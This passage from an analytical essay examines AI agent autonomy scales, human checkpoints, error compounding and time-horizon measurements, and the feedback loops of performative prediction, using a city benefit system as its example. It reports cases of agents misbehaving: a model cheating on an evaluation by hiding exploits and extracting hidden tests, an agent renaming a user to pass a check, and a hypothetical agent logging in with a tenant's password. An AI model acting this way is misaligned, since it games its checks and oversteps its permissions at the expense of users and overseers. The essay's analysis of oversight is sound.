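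In this account, the right level depends on the task. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 2 lets people keep practising skills they would otherwise lose. Level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions when the material is too complex for people to follow, so a user's intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

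Their central claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple task. The automatic benefit system is only a modest scoring model, but it is highly autonomous and can stop someone's rent money.

The step-by-step version is harder to place on the scale. The software leads the inquiry, as at level 3, but it needs approval for every action, as at level 1. The scale combines who plans with who authorises, so a city would have to specify both to describe its system accurately.

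A more serious difficulty for human control is that the "user" can be another AI system. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, because they want the levels to work for groups of agents. If the city had a second agent direct the first one closely, the first could have a low level of autonomy without any person taking part. This definition may be useful to developers who combine agents, but a tenant who wants to know whether a person considered her case would need a different measure.

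They also propose measuring the level with an "assisted evaluation". The assessor sets a threshold for success and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches the threshold on all of them, it counts as level 5. If not, the assessor first offers approvals and refusals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The level depends on the least involvement the agent needed.

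This test would detect a built-in checkpoint, because an agent that must wait for an officer will stall if no officer replies. But the result also depends on the agent's ability. Two agents could have the same design and the same optional help button, and the weaker one would receive a lower level because it needed to use the button. An assisted evaluation therefore partly mixes capability with autonomy, which the levels are meant to separate.

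### A scale adapted from driving

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their grades of autonomy from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. The "principal" is the person, group, or occasionally other AI system that directs the agent.

| Grade | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Act only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
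| A.1, restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks independently | Provides input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

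As the two right-hand columns show, each grade combines an ability with a degree of supervision. That makes sense for cars, where a driver has to pay attention mainly because the car can't yet handle every road. In a benefit office, the degree of supervision can depend on more than the system's ability. The law might require an officer's signature however good the software is. A system that could complete every inquiry alone but had to wait for that signature would fit A.5 by ability and a much lower grade by supervision.

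Unlike the five user roles, grade A.4 includes the idea that autonomy can depend on circumstances. A city might let its system decide alone when a tenant has one employer and a fixed rent, but send every other case to an officer. Stating which cases the system decides alone, and who checks that cases are sorted correctly, would then be more informative than calling the whole system "highly autonomous".

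### Limiting what an agent can reach

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends largely on the agent's tools, so it is close to permission or reach. They imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but often asks its user for feedback on its next actions, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy.

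Limiting an agent's tools and adding checkpoints give people different means of control. Removing tools limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't make it consult anyone more often. Adding a checkpoint to an agent that already poses little risk reduces that small risk but gives its user more work.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on regulated settings, treats autonomy and agency as two separate axes for designers. The autonomy axis uses the five user roles, slightly adapted. The agency axis has its own five levels. At the first, a model can only reason about the text it receives. The second adds safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth, the model can make changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case. At the fifth, it can make changes that are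 hard to undo, including payments and final submissions.

The paper argues that designers can't set the two axes independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer opportunities to correct errors, so the system is reliable only if its reach is limited to what the model can handle alone. Four designs illustrate the trade-off:

- A "baseline" system summarises text that a person pastes in, which is safe but saves little work.
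- A "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step.
- An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation all day and posts briefings, without the ability to change any record.
- A "transformative agent" completes a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step, while people only watch.

The paper considers the supertool and the monitor practical under strict rules, but the transformative agent mostly impractical, at least for now. This is a qualitative sketch, with no formula for how much reach a given level of autonomy permits. A stronger model would allow more of both autonomy and reach, so capability is a third variable. It affects which combinations are safe but doesn't determine which one a city should choose.

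Designers can use several tactics to move a system along the axes. A checkpoint pauses the agent at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. Escalation pauses the agent only when it judges that it needs help, for example because its confidence is low. Delegation replaces a person on a small task with another agent, which raises autonomy. On the other axis, designers can add or remove tools, restrict what a tool accepts, or hold a change as a draft until someone confirms it.

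In one of the paper's examples, a public body used agents to sort incoming documents and email each to the responsible department. The design had an expert confirm every classification before the email went out. As accuracy improved, the designers judged that misdirected documents had become rare enough to leave this checkpoint out of the live system. An expert now sees only the documents classified with low confidence.

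This is a reasonable design for routing mail, since whoever receives the wrong document can forward it. It would be much less reasonable for stopping rent payments. The software escalates only the cases it flags as likely errors, so a mistake it made with high confidence about the tenant's earnings would never reach an officer.

### The argument against full autonomy

Limiting an agent's reach can make high autonomy acceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy, because risks to people increase as users cede more control.

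One five-level scale grades systems by how much the model determines what a program does next. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the fifth, the model is a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs new code.

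Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, products, industry surveys, case studies and the press, and sorted them under fourteen values, such as accuracy and privacy. They considered how greater autonomy would affect each value, and found both benefits and risks for some of them. An agent that needs less guidance can offer more help, and an accurate one can save more time. But for safety, security and privacy, they conclude that greater autonomy increases the risk.

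Language models produce plausible falsehoods, and when a model acts in several steps, an early error affects everything that follows. Actions that are safe individually can also combine into a harmful sequence. Guardrails cover only what people foresaw, and a more autonomous agent can do more things that they didn't foresee. Trust makes this worse because people are less likely to question a system that is usually right. At the first four levels, developers still control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a breach they never considered. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit to offset these risks, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

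They support the conclusion with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence for keeping people involved in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. It also shows that those people needed a second source to compare with the first. An officer who sees only the benefit system's summary of a tenant's file has no second source.

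The analysis explains why risk could rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure harm at each level, so it can't show how steeply risk rises or whether it rises in every setting. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, with twelve arguments and replies to six objections. However, they define the highest of their three levels differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.

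These differences affect what a ban would cover. The automatic benefit system doesn't write code or set its own objectives, so it isn't fully autonomous under either paper's definition. But if city staff can only read its log and switch it off, it has the highest level of autonomy defined by Feng and colleagues. A government could ban fully autonomous agents, as Mitchell and colleagues define them, without changing the tenant's situation.

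### Stakes, reversibility and the human alternative

One reply is that risk depends on what a system can affect as well as on who controls it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for this by grading a system's efficacy, or its power to affect its environment. A system that only observes gets E.0 in any environment. One with limited influence gets E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it affects the world only through people, and E.3 if it acts directly on physical things. One with comprehensive control of a physical environment gets E.5. They reject full autonomy as a goal unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

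By this reasoning, an unattended program that reads legislation is less dangerous than a closely supervised one that can send eviction notices. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this, because their claim is most plausible for systems that differ only in autonomy. For example, removing the officer from a benefit system without changing the system's powers probably does add risk. The reply refutes the stronger claim that a regulator could rank different systems by autonomy alone.

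The efficacy grades also have a gap, because the automatic benefit system fits none of their three environments well. It changes a payment file, which involves neither working through a person nor handling physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might need to be added.

Reversibility is a separate factor because it doesn't depend on who approves an action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* makes this point about tools: a payment that is costly to recover remains so after an officer approves it. The consequences can be harder to undo than the action. The city can restore a stopped payment in seconds, but that won't return a flat the tenant lost two months earlier. Holding each stop as a draft for three weeks would help, provided someone told the tenant in time for her to object.

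How well people would do the same job also matters. Mitchell and colleagues grant that software isn't affected by mood, hunger or tiredness, although it carries biases from its training data and can be inconsistent in other ways. If officers make more mistakes than the system, requiring their approval could make decisions worse.

Whether an officer's review reduces errors depends on how carefully she does it. As an invented example, suppose the system proposes to stop 1,000 payments and is wrong about 50 of them. A careful officer refuses 30 of the wrong stops but also mistakenly refuses 20 correct ones. That leaves 20 wrong stops and 20 overpayments that continue, so the total falls from 50 errors to 40. A hurried officer refuses only 5 of the wrong stops and the same 20 correct ones, which leaves 65 errors. If both kinds of error count equally, that is 15 more than the city would have without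 her review.

But the errors aren't equally serious. An overpayment that continues for another month costs the city some money, whereas a family may lose its home because of a wrong stop. Even the hurried officer prevents five wrong stops, so the city might reasonably keep her, though it would do better to give her more time. Feng and colleagues observe that, among agents that could earn money for themselves, a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 one if the user approves each step as a formality. Having an officer in the role therefore doesn't establish that the city has kept much control.

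Together, these replies weaken any general rule that less autonomy is safer, but they have less effect on the argument about the top level of autonomy. Limiting an agent's reach makes high autonomy tolerable only while the limits hold. A system that can write and run code beyond its predefined constraints might extend its own reach, and restricting it to read-only access would then no longer protect people.

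In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues describe the highest level as a model that creates and runs new code, which is too broad because it omits the qualification about constraints. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a tool that matches applicants with public funding, in which an agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable rules. No person approves the individual rules, but they run in a sandbox, a closed environment isolated from other systems. The sandbox prevents a faulty rule from damaging a database, but the rule could still hide a grant from everyone entitled to it, so a person has reason to check the rules even though the agent's reach is small.

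### After launch

All these scales describe an arrangement at a single point in time. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and states the highest level at which it may operate. A change to the agent's technical specification or its surroundings, such as a new tool, can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must apply again. This would catch a new connection between the benefit system and tax records but, like any review triggered only by an update, could miss the notes building up in the system's memory.

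Some changes of this kind are part of the design. Feng and colleagues expect that a level 3 agent may need a "training period" with its user to learn what the user knows and when to ask. By the end it may ask different questions, or fewer, and still be at level 3. They also suggest that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions, without any change in the approver's formal role.

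The other scales have similar gaps. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, an agent reaches the fourth level when the model controls iteration, or whether the program takes another step. This treats iteration as a degree of autonomy, so the step-by-step benefit system would rank high for directing a long inquiry even though an officer can refuse every action. The scale also does not measure how much a system carries over from one inquiry to the next. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats memory as part of an agent's internal structure, largely independent of the paper's two axes, so two systems at the same position could differ greatly in how much they carry over.

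A certifier could narrow the gap between testing and actual use by testing a copy of the benefit system that includes its accumulated notes. But the assessors reviewing the copy's proposals would be paying attention, while the officer who had approved the system's last two hundred proposals might not be.

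## How repeated steps within one task change behaviour

Wiping the benefit system's memory before every case would remove the old notes, but the system could still behave differently at the end of a long inquiry than at the start. Its context changes during the inquiry, though its weights don't. By step 100, the text the model reads before acting includes 99 earlier actions and their results.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) call this contextual adaptation in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They contrast it with parametric adaptation, such as when a robotic gripper updates its settings after a failed grasp.

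### The cycle and its origin

The usual way of running a language-model agent goes back to *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reason" and "act". Earlier systems mostly either reasoned step by step without using outside information or predicted actions without reasoning in words about the goal.

ReAct combined reasoning and acting in one loop. Before each action, such as a Wikipedia search, the model writes a "thought", a passage of reasoning that changes only the text the model reads next. After reading the result of the action, called an observation, the model can revise its approach in the next thought.

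*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) restates the cycle formally. At step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ from a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in the context *c*ₜ. The context consists of all earlier actions and observations. The model's weights determine π and stay fixed, so any difference in behaviour between step 1 and step 100 comes from *c*ₜ, apart from some randomness in the model's word choice.

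In the tenant's case, the system might begin by requesting her payslips, which cover five weeks. It then compares weekly earnings, finds that they agree, and ends the inquiry. If the payslips had covered four weeks, the same model might have contacted the employer about undeclared overtime, then checked her bank statements, and by step 30 been treating the case as possible fraud.

The original experiments tested ReAct on two sets of questions that a model could research in Wikipedia. ReAct did better than acting without reasoning and about as well as reasoning without acting. A combination of ReAct and reasoning alone did best overall.

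*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It found that the gains came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Trivial changes to those examples, such as synonyms, affected performance. The point about context still holds, because observations change what the model reads. But the finding gives an officer reason to be cautious when reading the system's thoughts, since a sensible thought followed by a sensible action doesn't prove that the thought produced the action.

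### Errors and repairs

Suppose that each step of an inquiry has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task and repairs none of them, its chance of success is about 37%. If it catches and repairs half its errors, the chance rises to about 61%. If it repairs 90%, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In general, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate per step, *r* is the share of errors repaired and *n* is the number of steps.

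Repairs can also introduce errors. If the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes but spoils 1% of correct steps while checking its work, its success rate falls to about 33%, slightly lower than with no checking. Iteration therefore raises reliability only if the agent can tell wrong steps from right ones.

Newer models seem better than older ones at adapting to their mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared 31 failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with 32 runs of a later model. The early model tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while the later one was markedly more able to adapt. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

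Reid and colleagues point out that software is an unusually favourable setting because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, checking the output takes a qualified practitioner. In long-term planning, nobody has a correct answer to compare it with, and an early error compounds through every later step. A benefit inquiry is closer to law, since no error message appears if the system wrongly infers that the tenant has a partner living with her.

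### The constant-failure-rate model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works alone, since it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than the expert would.

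Long tasks in METR's sense involve a lot of iteration. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline, which is that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, like the quantity of a radioactive substance over time, and the 50% horizon, *h*, would be its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* would be 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day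 task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord thought a constant failure rate would be indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing one of them fails the whole task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, from which the model predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

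The prediction for 80% is easy to compare with published figures.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 0.25 |

The Sonnet figures are the ones Ord used. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and the 80% horizon comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

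All three reported horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies about three times as long. Agents seem to fail more often on fairly short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest.

The figures are too rough to measure the gap precisely. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview, so that model's 50% horizon could be longer and the misfit larger. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two horizons also aren't independent. Both come from one fitted curve with two parameters, so better performance on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

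### Whether the risk falls or rises during a task

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change over time. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 if the rate is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. κ was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took this to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas models keep a higher background rate of failure.

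This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. He also stressed how little we can learn from the data about high reliability. The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's own, but its estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. For an office that stops people's rent money, the 99% horizon matters much more than the 50% horizon.

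A falling failure rate would be good news for long inquiries, because an agent that had reached step 50 without failing would be less likely to fail at step 51 than at step 1. But the curves come from comparing different tasks, with no task measured at two lengths, so differences between tasks can produce the same pattern.

If a system handles 100 easy inquiries, with a 1% chance of failing at each step, and 100 hard ones, with a 10% chance, about 11 of the 200 will fail at the first step, or 5.5%. After twenty steps, about 82 easy inquiries but only 12 hard ones will remain, and the failure rate per step among them will have fallen to about 2.2%, even though no single inquiry has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

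METR's results suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for the kind of curve METR fits, the failure rate within each task could fall, stay constant or rise if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio is well below a quarter. The other two ratios in the table are so close to a quarter that rounding could put them on either side.

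Running the same task more than once helps show whether an agent's failure rate rises as the task goes on. Suppose an agent attempts many two-hour tasks twice each. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that both attempts succeed equals the chance of succeeding once on comparable four-hour tasks. If the rate rises within a task, two successes at two hours are more likely than one at four. The chance of both succeeding then matches the chance of succeeding once on a shorter task, perhaps one of three hours.

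Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that compared single attempts at a task with sets of four. The task length at which all four attempts succeeded half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length for a single attempt. A constant failure rate within each task would have made it four times shorter, so the result leans towards a failure rate that rises during the task.

Zhao's own analysis of METR's data found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling rate. In the older data release, the evidence counted against both a constant and a falling rate for all five of the most capable models. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that Zhao could test by comparing runs launched at different times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed, none of ten models showed this result.

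These results depend on the assumptions that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same as tasks get longer, and that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues. Neither assumption can be verified from the data. If four-hour tasks are more than twice as difficult for an agent as two-hour tasks, the results would look the same even if the agent's performance didn't decline during a run.

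Zhao's result makes it hard to accept Hamilton's and Ord's conclusion that the failure rate falls, but it doesn't establish that the rate rises. It also weakens Hamilton's inference about people, because their low κ could partly reflect differences between tasks or between the people who attempted them.

The error rate may rise during a task because models condition on their own errors. A model continues the text it has been given, so several mistakes in that text may make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues study this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which Zhao lists among the controlled experiments that score errors step by step or vary the length of a single task. These experiments directly examine what happens within a task, so they are a better guide here than another curve fitted to horizons.

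If the effect is strong, the earlier calculation overestimates how well an agent corrects its errors, because it is based on the assumption that the agent is as good at catching its fifth error as its first. An agent with four uncorrected misreadings in its context may well rely on them when interpreting the next document.

### Newer figures and messier work

METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people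 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He estimates that, in real work inside AI companies, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success at Google and tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows a project can finish a task much faster. Naam reports an estimate that this could account for as much as a factor of ten, but he finds gaps of more than a factor of thirty.

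A housing-benefit inquiry is more like this sort of work than like METR's original tasks. The records are incomplete, the tenant may misunderstand a question, and two competent officers can disagree about whether an explanation is credible. The city couldn't safely assume that the system will handle a forty-step inquiry well because it has a sixteen-hour time horizon on software tasks.

### Pursuing the goal with growing side effects

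Feedback during use can help an agent achieve its objective while making the harmful side effects of its actions worse. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking happens in training, when a model learns to score well in ways its developers didn't intend. In-context reward hacking needs no training, because the feedback reaches the model through its context.

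Pan and colleagues described two mechanisms. A model can refine its outputs, producing new versions based on how earlier ones performed. It can also refine its policy, changing its general approach to a task when the environment obstructs it.

The benefit office could encounter both. Suppose the city wants tenants to answer letters faster and gives the system only the reply rate for each draft. A slightly sterner letter gets more replies, so the system makes the next draft sterner still. By the tenth version, replies are at a record high, but the letters have frightened some tenants into dropping valid claims.

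Or suppose that the system needs payslips and the employer's website refuses it access. After several refusals, it finds the tenant's own password in a scanned letter and logs in as her. Nobody asked it to do this, and it probably would not have done so at step 1, when asking the employer still looked likely to work. The refusals changed its behaviour. A test that presented each letter or request on its own would miss both problems, because they develop only over several rounds.

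Miehling and colleagues describe a similar case from an experiment in a simulated workplace. An agent couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it renamed another user to match, and the task was then complete by a literal check.

More recent models also exploit feedback. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions so that the results would reveal information about the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct harness. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

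The submissions with hidden exploits are a clear example of an agent misusing iteration, since revealing the tests helps the agent only if it has a later round in which to use them. But METR was measuring capability, and it didn't report whether side effects grew from one round to the next. It notes that the prompts in an evaluation can also affect how often a model cheats. The results show that a capable model will sometimes use feedback in ways its instructions rule out, but they don't test either of Pan and colleagues' mechanisms.

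Figures on how often agents recover from errors are hard to interpret. An agent that meets an obstacle and tries another way may be correcting an error or evading a restriction, and a success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Drift from instructions

An agent can also depart from its instructions without any reward for doing so. At the start of the tenant's inquiry, the officer might tell the agent to examine only March. By step 60, that instruction is a tiny part of a context filled with bank statements from other months, and the agent may start making inquiries about January.

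*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a way to measure when this kind of lapse occurs. In its experiments, agents could hold off from an action called "claiming", which ended the episode for them, for up to 20 steps. The method records the step at which each agent first claimed, and counts an agent that never claimed as having lasted at least 20. It then estimates the risk of claiming at each step among the agents that haven't yet done so:

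logit *h*ᵢ(*t*) = αₜ + **X**ᵢᵀ**β**

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* claims at step *t*, and logit converts that chance into log-odds. Each step has its own baseline, αₜ, so the risk can rise, fall or do both. **X**ᵢ describes the model and the experimental conditions, and **β** measures their effects.

A city could use the same method with any rule it cares about, such as "don't contact the employer without permission", by recording the first step at which the system breaks it. The city would learn far more from this than from a success rate, because an inquiry can break the rule and still reach the right answer. A risk that fell over time would still be difficult to interpret, because the runs that last to step 15 exclude those that went wrong early, just as the surviving inquiries in the earlier example were mostly the easy ones.

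Zhao suggests experiments that could distinguish between these explanations by running the same task to several lengths and inserting errors. The city could copy a real inquiry at step 30, change one payslip figure in one copy, and run both copies many times. If the altered runs contained more unrelated mistakes than the unaltered ones, earlier errors would be causing later ones. If the agent soon corrected the figure, that would show it can recover.

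### The officer who approved the first step

Suppose an officer approves the system's opening request for payslips, and the system then carries out another 39 steps alone. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no errors are corrected, the inquiry has a 66.9% chance of being free of errors. A perfect check of the first step raises that chance only to 67.6%, so the officer adds almost nothing to the reliability of the result.

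Whether the failure rate rises or falls during an inquiry affects which steps are most useful for her to check. If it falls, those are the early steps. If it rises, she checked the system when it was least likely to fail and left it alone when it was most likely to. The evidence from time horizons doesn't show which is true for software tasks, let alone for benefit claims, so the city would have to test its own system on its own cases.

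She could also have read the system's whole context at the first step, which held only the tenant's file and the city's instructions. By step 40, the system is responding to text she has mostly never seen, including the employer's reply, a landlord's email and its own interpretations of both.

The officer can't tell from the final recommendation how the system reached it. "The tenant has undeclared earnings" could follow from a careful comparison of records, a misread payslip at step 6, or a login that nobody authorised. If the officer can examine an inquiry only once, she should usually do it just before the payment stops, using the full record of actions and results. She can then find the misread payslip or the unauthorised login while the tenant still has the money for her rent.

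## How repeated exchange with people changes the system and its users

A stopped payment can change a tenant's next claim, for example if she loses her flat and applies again from a hostel. If the city retrains its model each year on recent claims, the model will learn partly from the effects of its own earlier decisions.

The people who use or supervise a system can change too. An officer who has compared her opinion with the system's output a thousand times may judge files differently than she did in her first week.

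### Predictions that change their own data

Ordinary training assumes that a model's predictions don't affect what it predicts. That holds for a weather forecast, but not when a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant who looks risky, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions that influence their outcomes "performative" and analyse what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on the results.

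Let θ stand for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when the institution makes decisions with that model. In ordinary training, *D* is the same whatever θ is. The loss, ℓ(*z*; θ), is the penalty for the model's error on a case *z*. Retraining then follows this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

In the benefit office, retraining means using the current model for a year, collecting the resulting claims and findings, and choosing whichever model would have made the smallest errors on them. A model is at a stable point if retraining returns the same model. It is then the best model for the data its own use produces.

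Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have these meanings:

- Sensitivity (ε) is how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The size of a shift is its "earth mover's distance", the least effort needed to turn one pile of data into another, counting both how much must move and how far.
- Smoothness (β) limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point changes slightly. A smaller β means a gentler change.
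- Strong convexity (γ) is the least curvature the loss can have. A loss with a large γ is shaped like a steep bowl, so a small change in the data can't move its lowest point very far.

The condition limits the combined strength of two effects, the model's effect on the data and the data's effect on the retrained model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if this number is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking whichever model the institution started with.

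If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle. In one deliberately extreme example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A city could see a milder version if a high predicted rate of misreporting led to such stern warnings that every tenant reported correctly. The next model would predict no misreporting, the warnings would stop, and the misreporting would return.

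The data can also shift because people learn what the model rewards. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, without becoming more likely to repay. A tenant who hears that hostel addresses trigger checks might similarly give her sister's address.

### A fraud rate that doubles

Suppose that the city's inspectors find fraud in 10% of hostel residents' claims when they make ordinary checks. They search harder when the model's estimate for a group is high, and therefore find more. The measured rate is 0.10 plus half the previous estimate:

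*r*ₜ₊₁ = 0.10 + 0.5*r*ₜ

The residents' conduct is the same every year. Ordinary checks simply miss some of what a harder search would find.

| Year | Estimate in use | Rate that inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The remaining distance to 0.20 halves each year, as the theorem implies. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5, which is below that ratio, so retraining must converge.

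At the stable point, the model predicts that inspectors will find fraud in 20% of claims, and they do. An auditor who compared the predictions with the findings would see no error. But another group that behaved the same way and received only ordinary checks would have a measured rate of 10%. The hostel residents would look twice as dishonest because the city had checked their claims more thoroughly.

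A stronger reaction would make the distortion worse. If each percentage point in the estimate led inspectors to find another 0.8 points of fraud, the measured rate would approach 50%, provided there were enough minor irregularities to find.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the performative optimum, the model with the lowest average loss on the data it produces. In the fraud example, the average squared error is 0.10 + 0.30*r*, which is 0.16 at the stable point and 0.10 if the model always predicts zero. The error is lower at zero because a low estimate leads to lighter searches and fewer discoveries, and rare discoveries are easier to predict. Zero is therefore the performative optimum, but it is no better than the stable estimate of 0.20 as a measure of how many residents commit fraud. To measure that, the city would need to search some claims from every group equally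 hard, whatever the model predicted.

The two points are close together when feedback is weak but can be far apart when it is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data. A city that waits for its estimates to stop changing could therefore end up with the worst available model.

The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever an institution uses it. This is doubtful for people who remember what happened to them. If the city went back to last year's model, a tenant who had since lost her flat would still be in the hostel, so the data might not match last year's.

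### When patrols follow their own records

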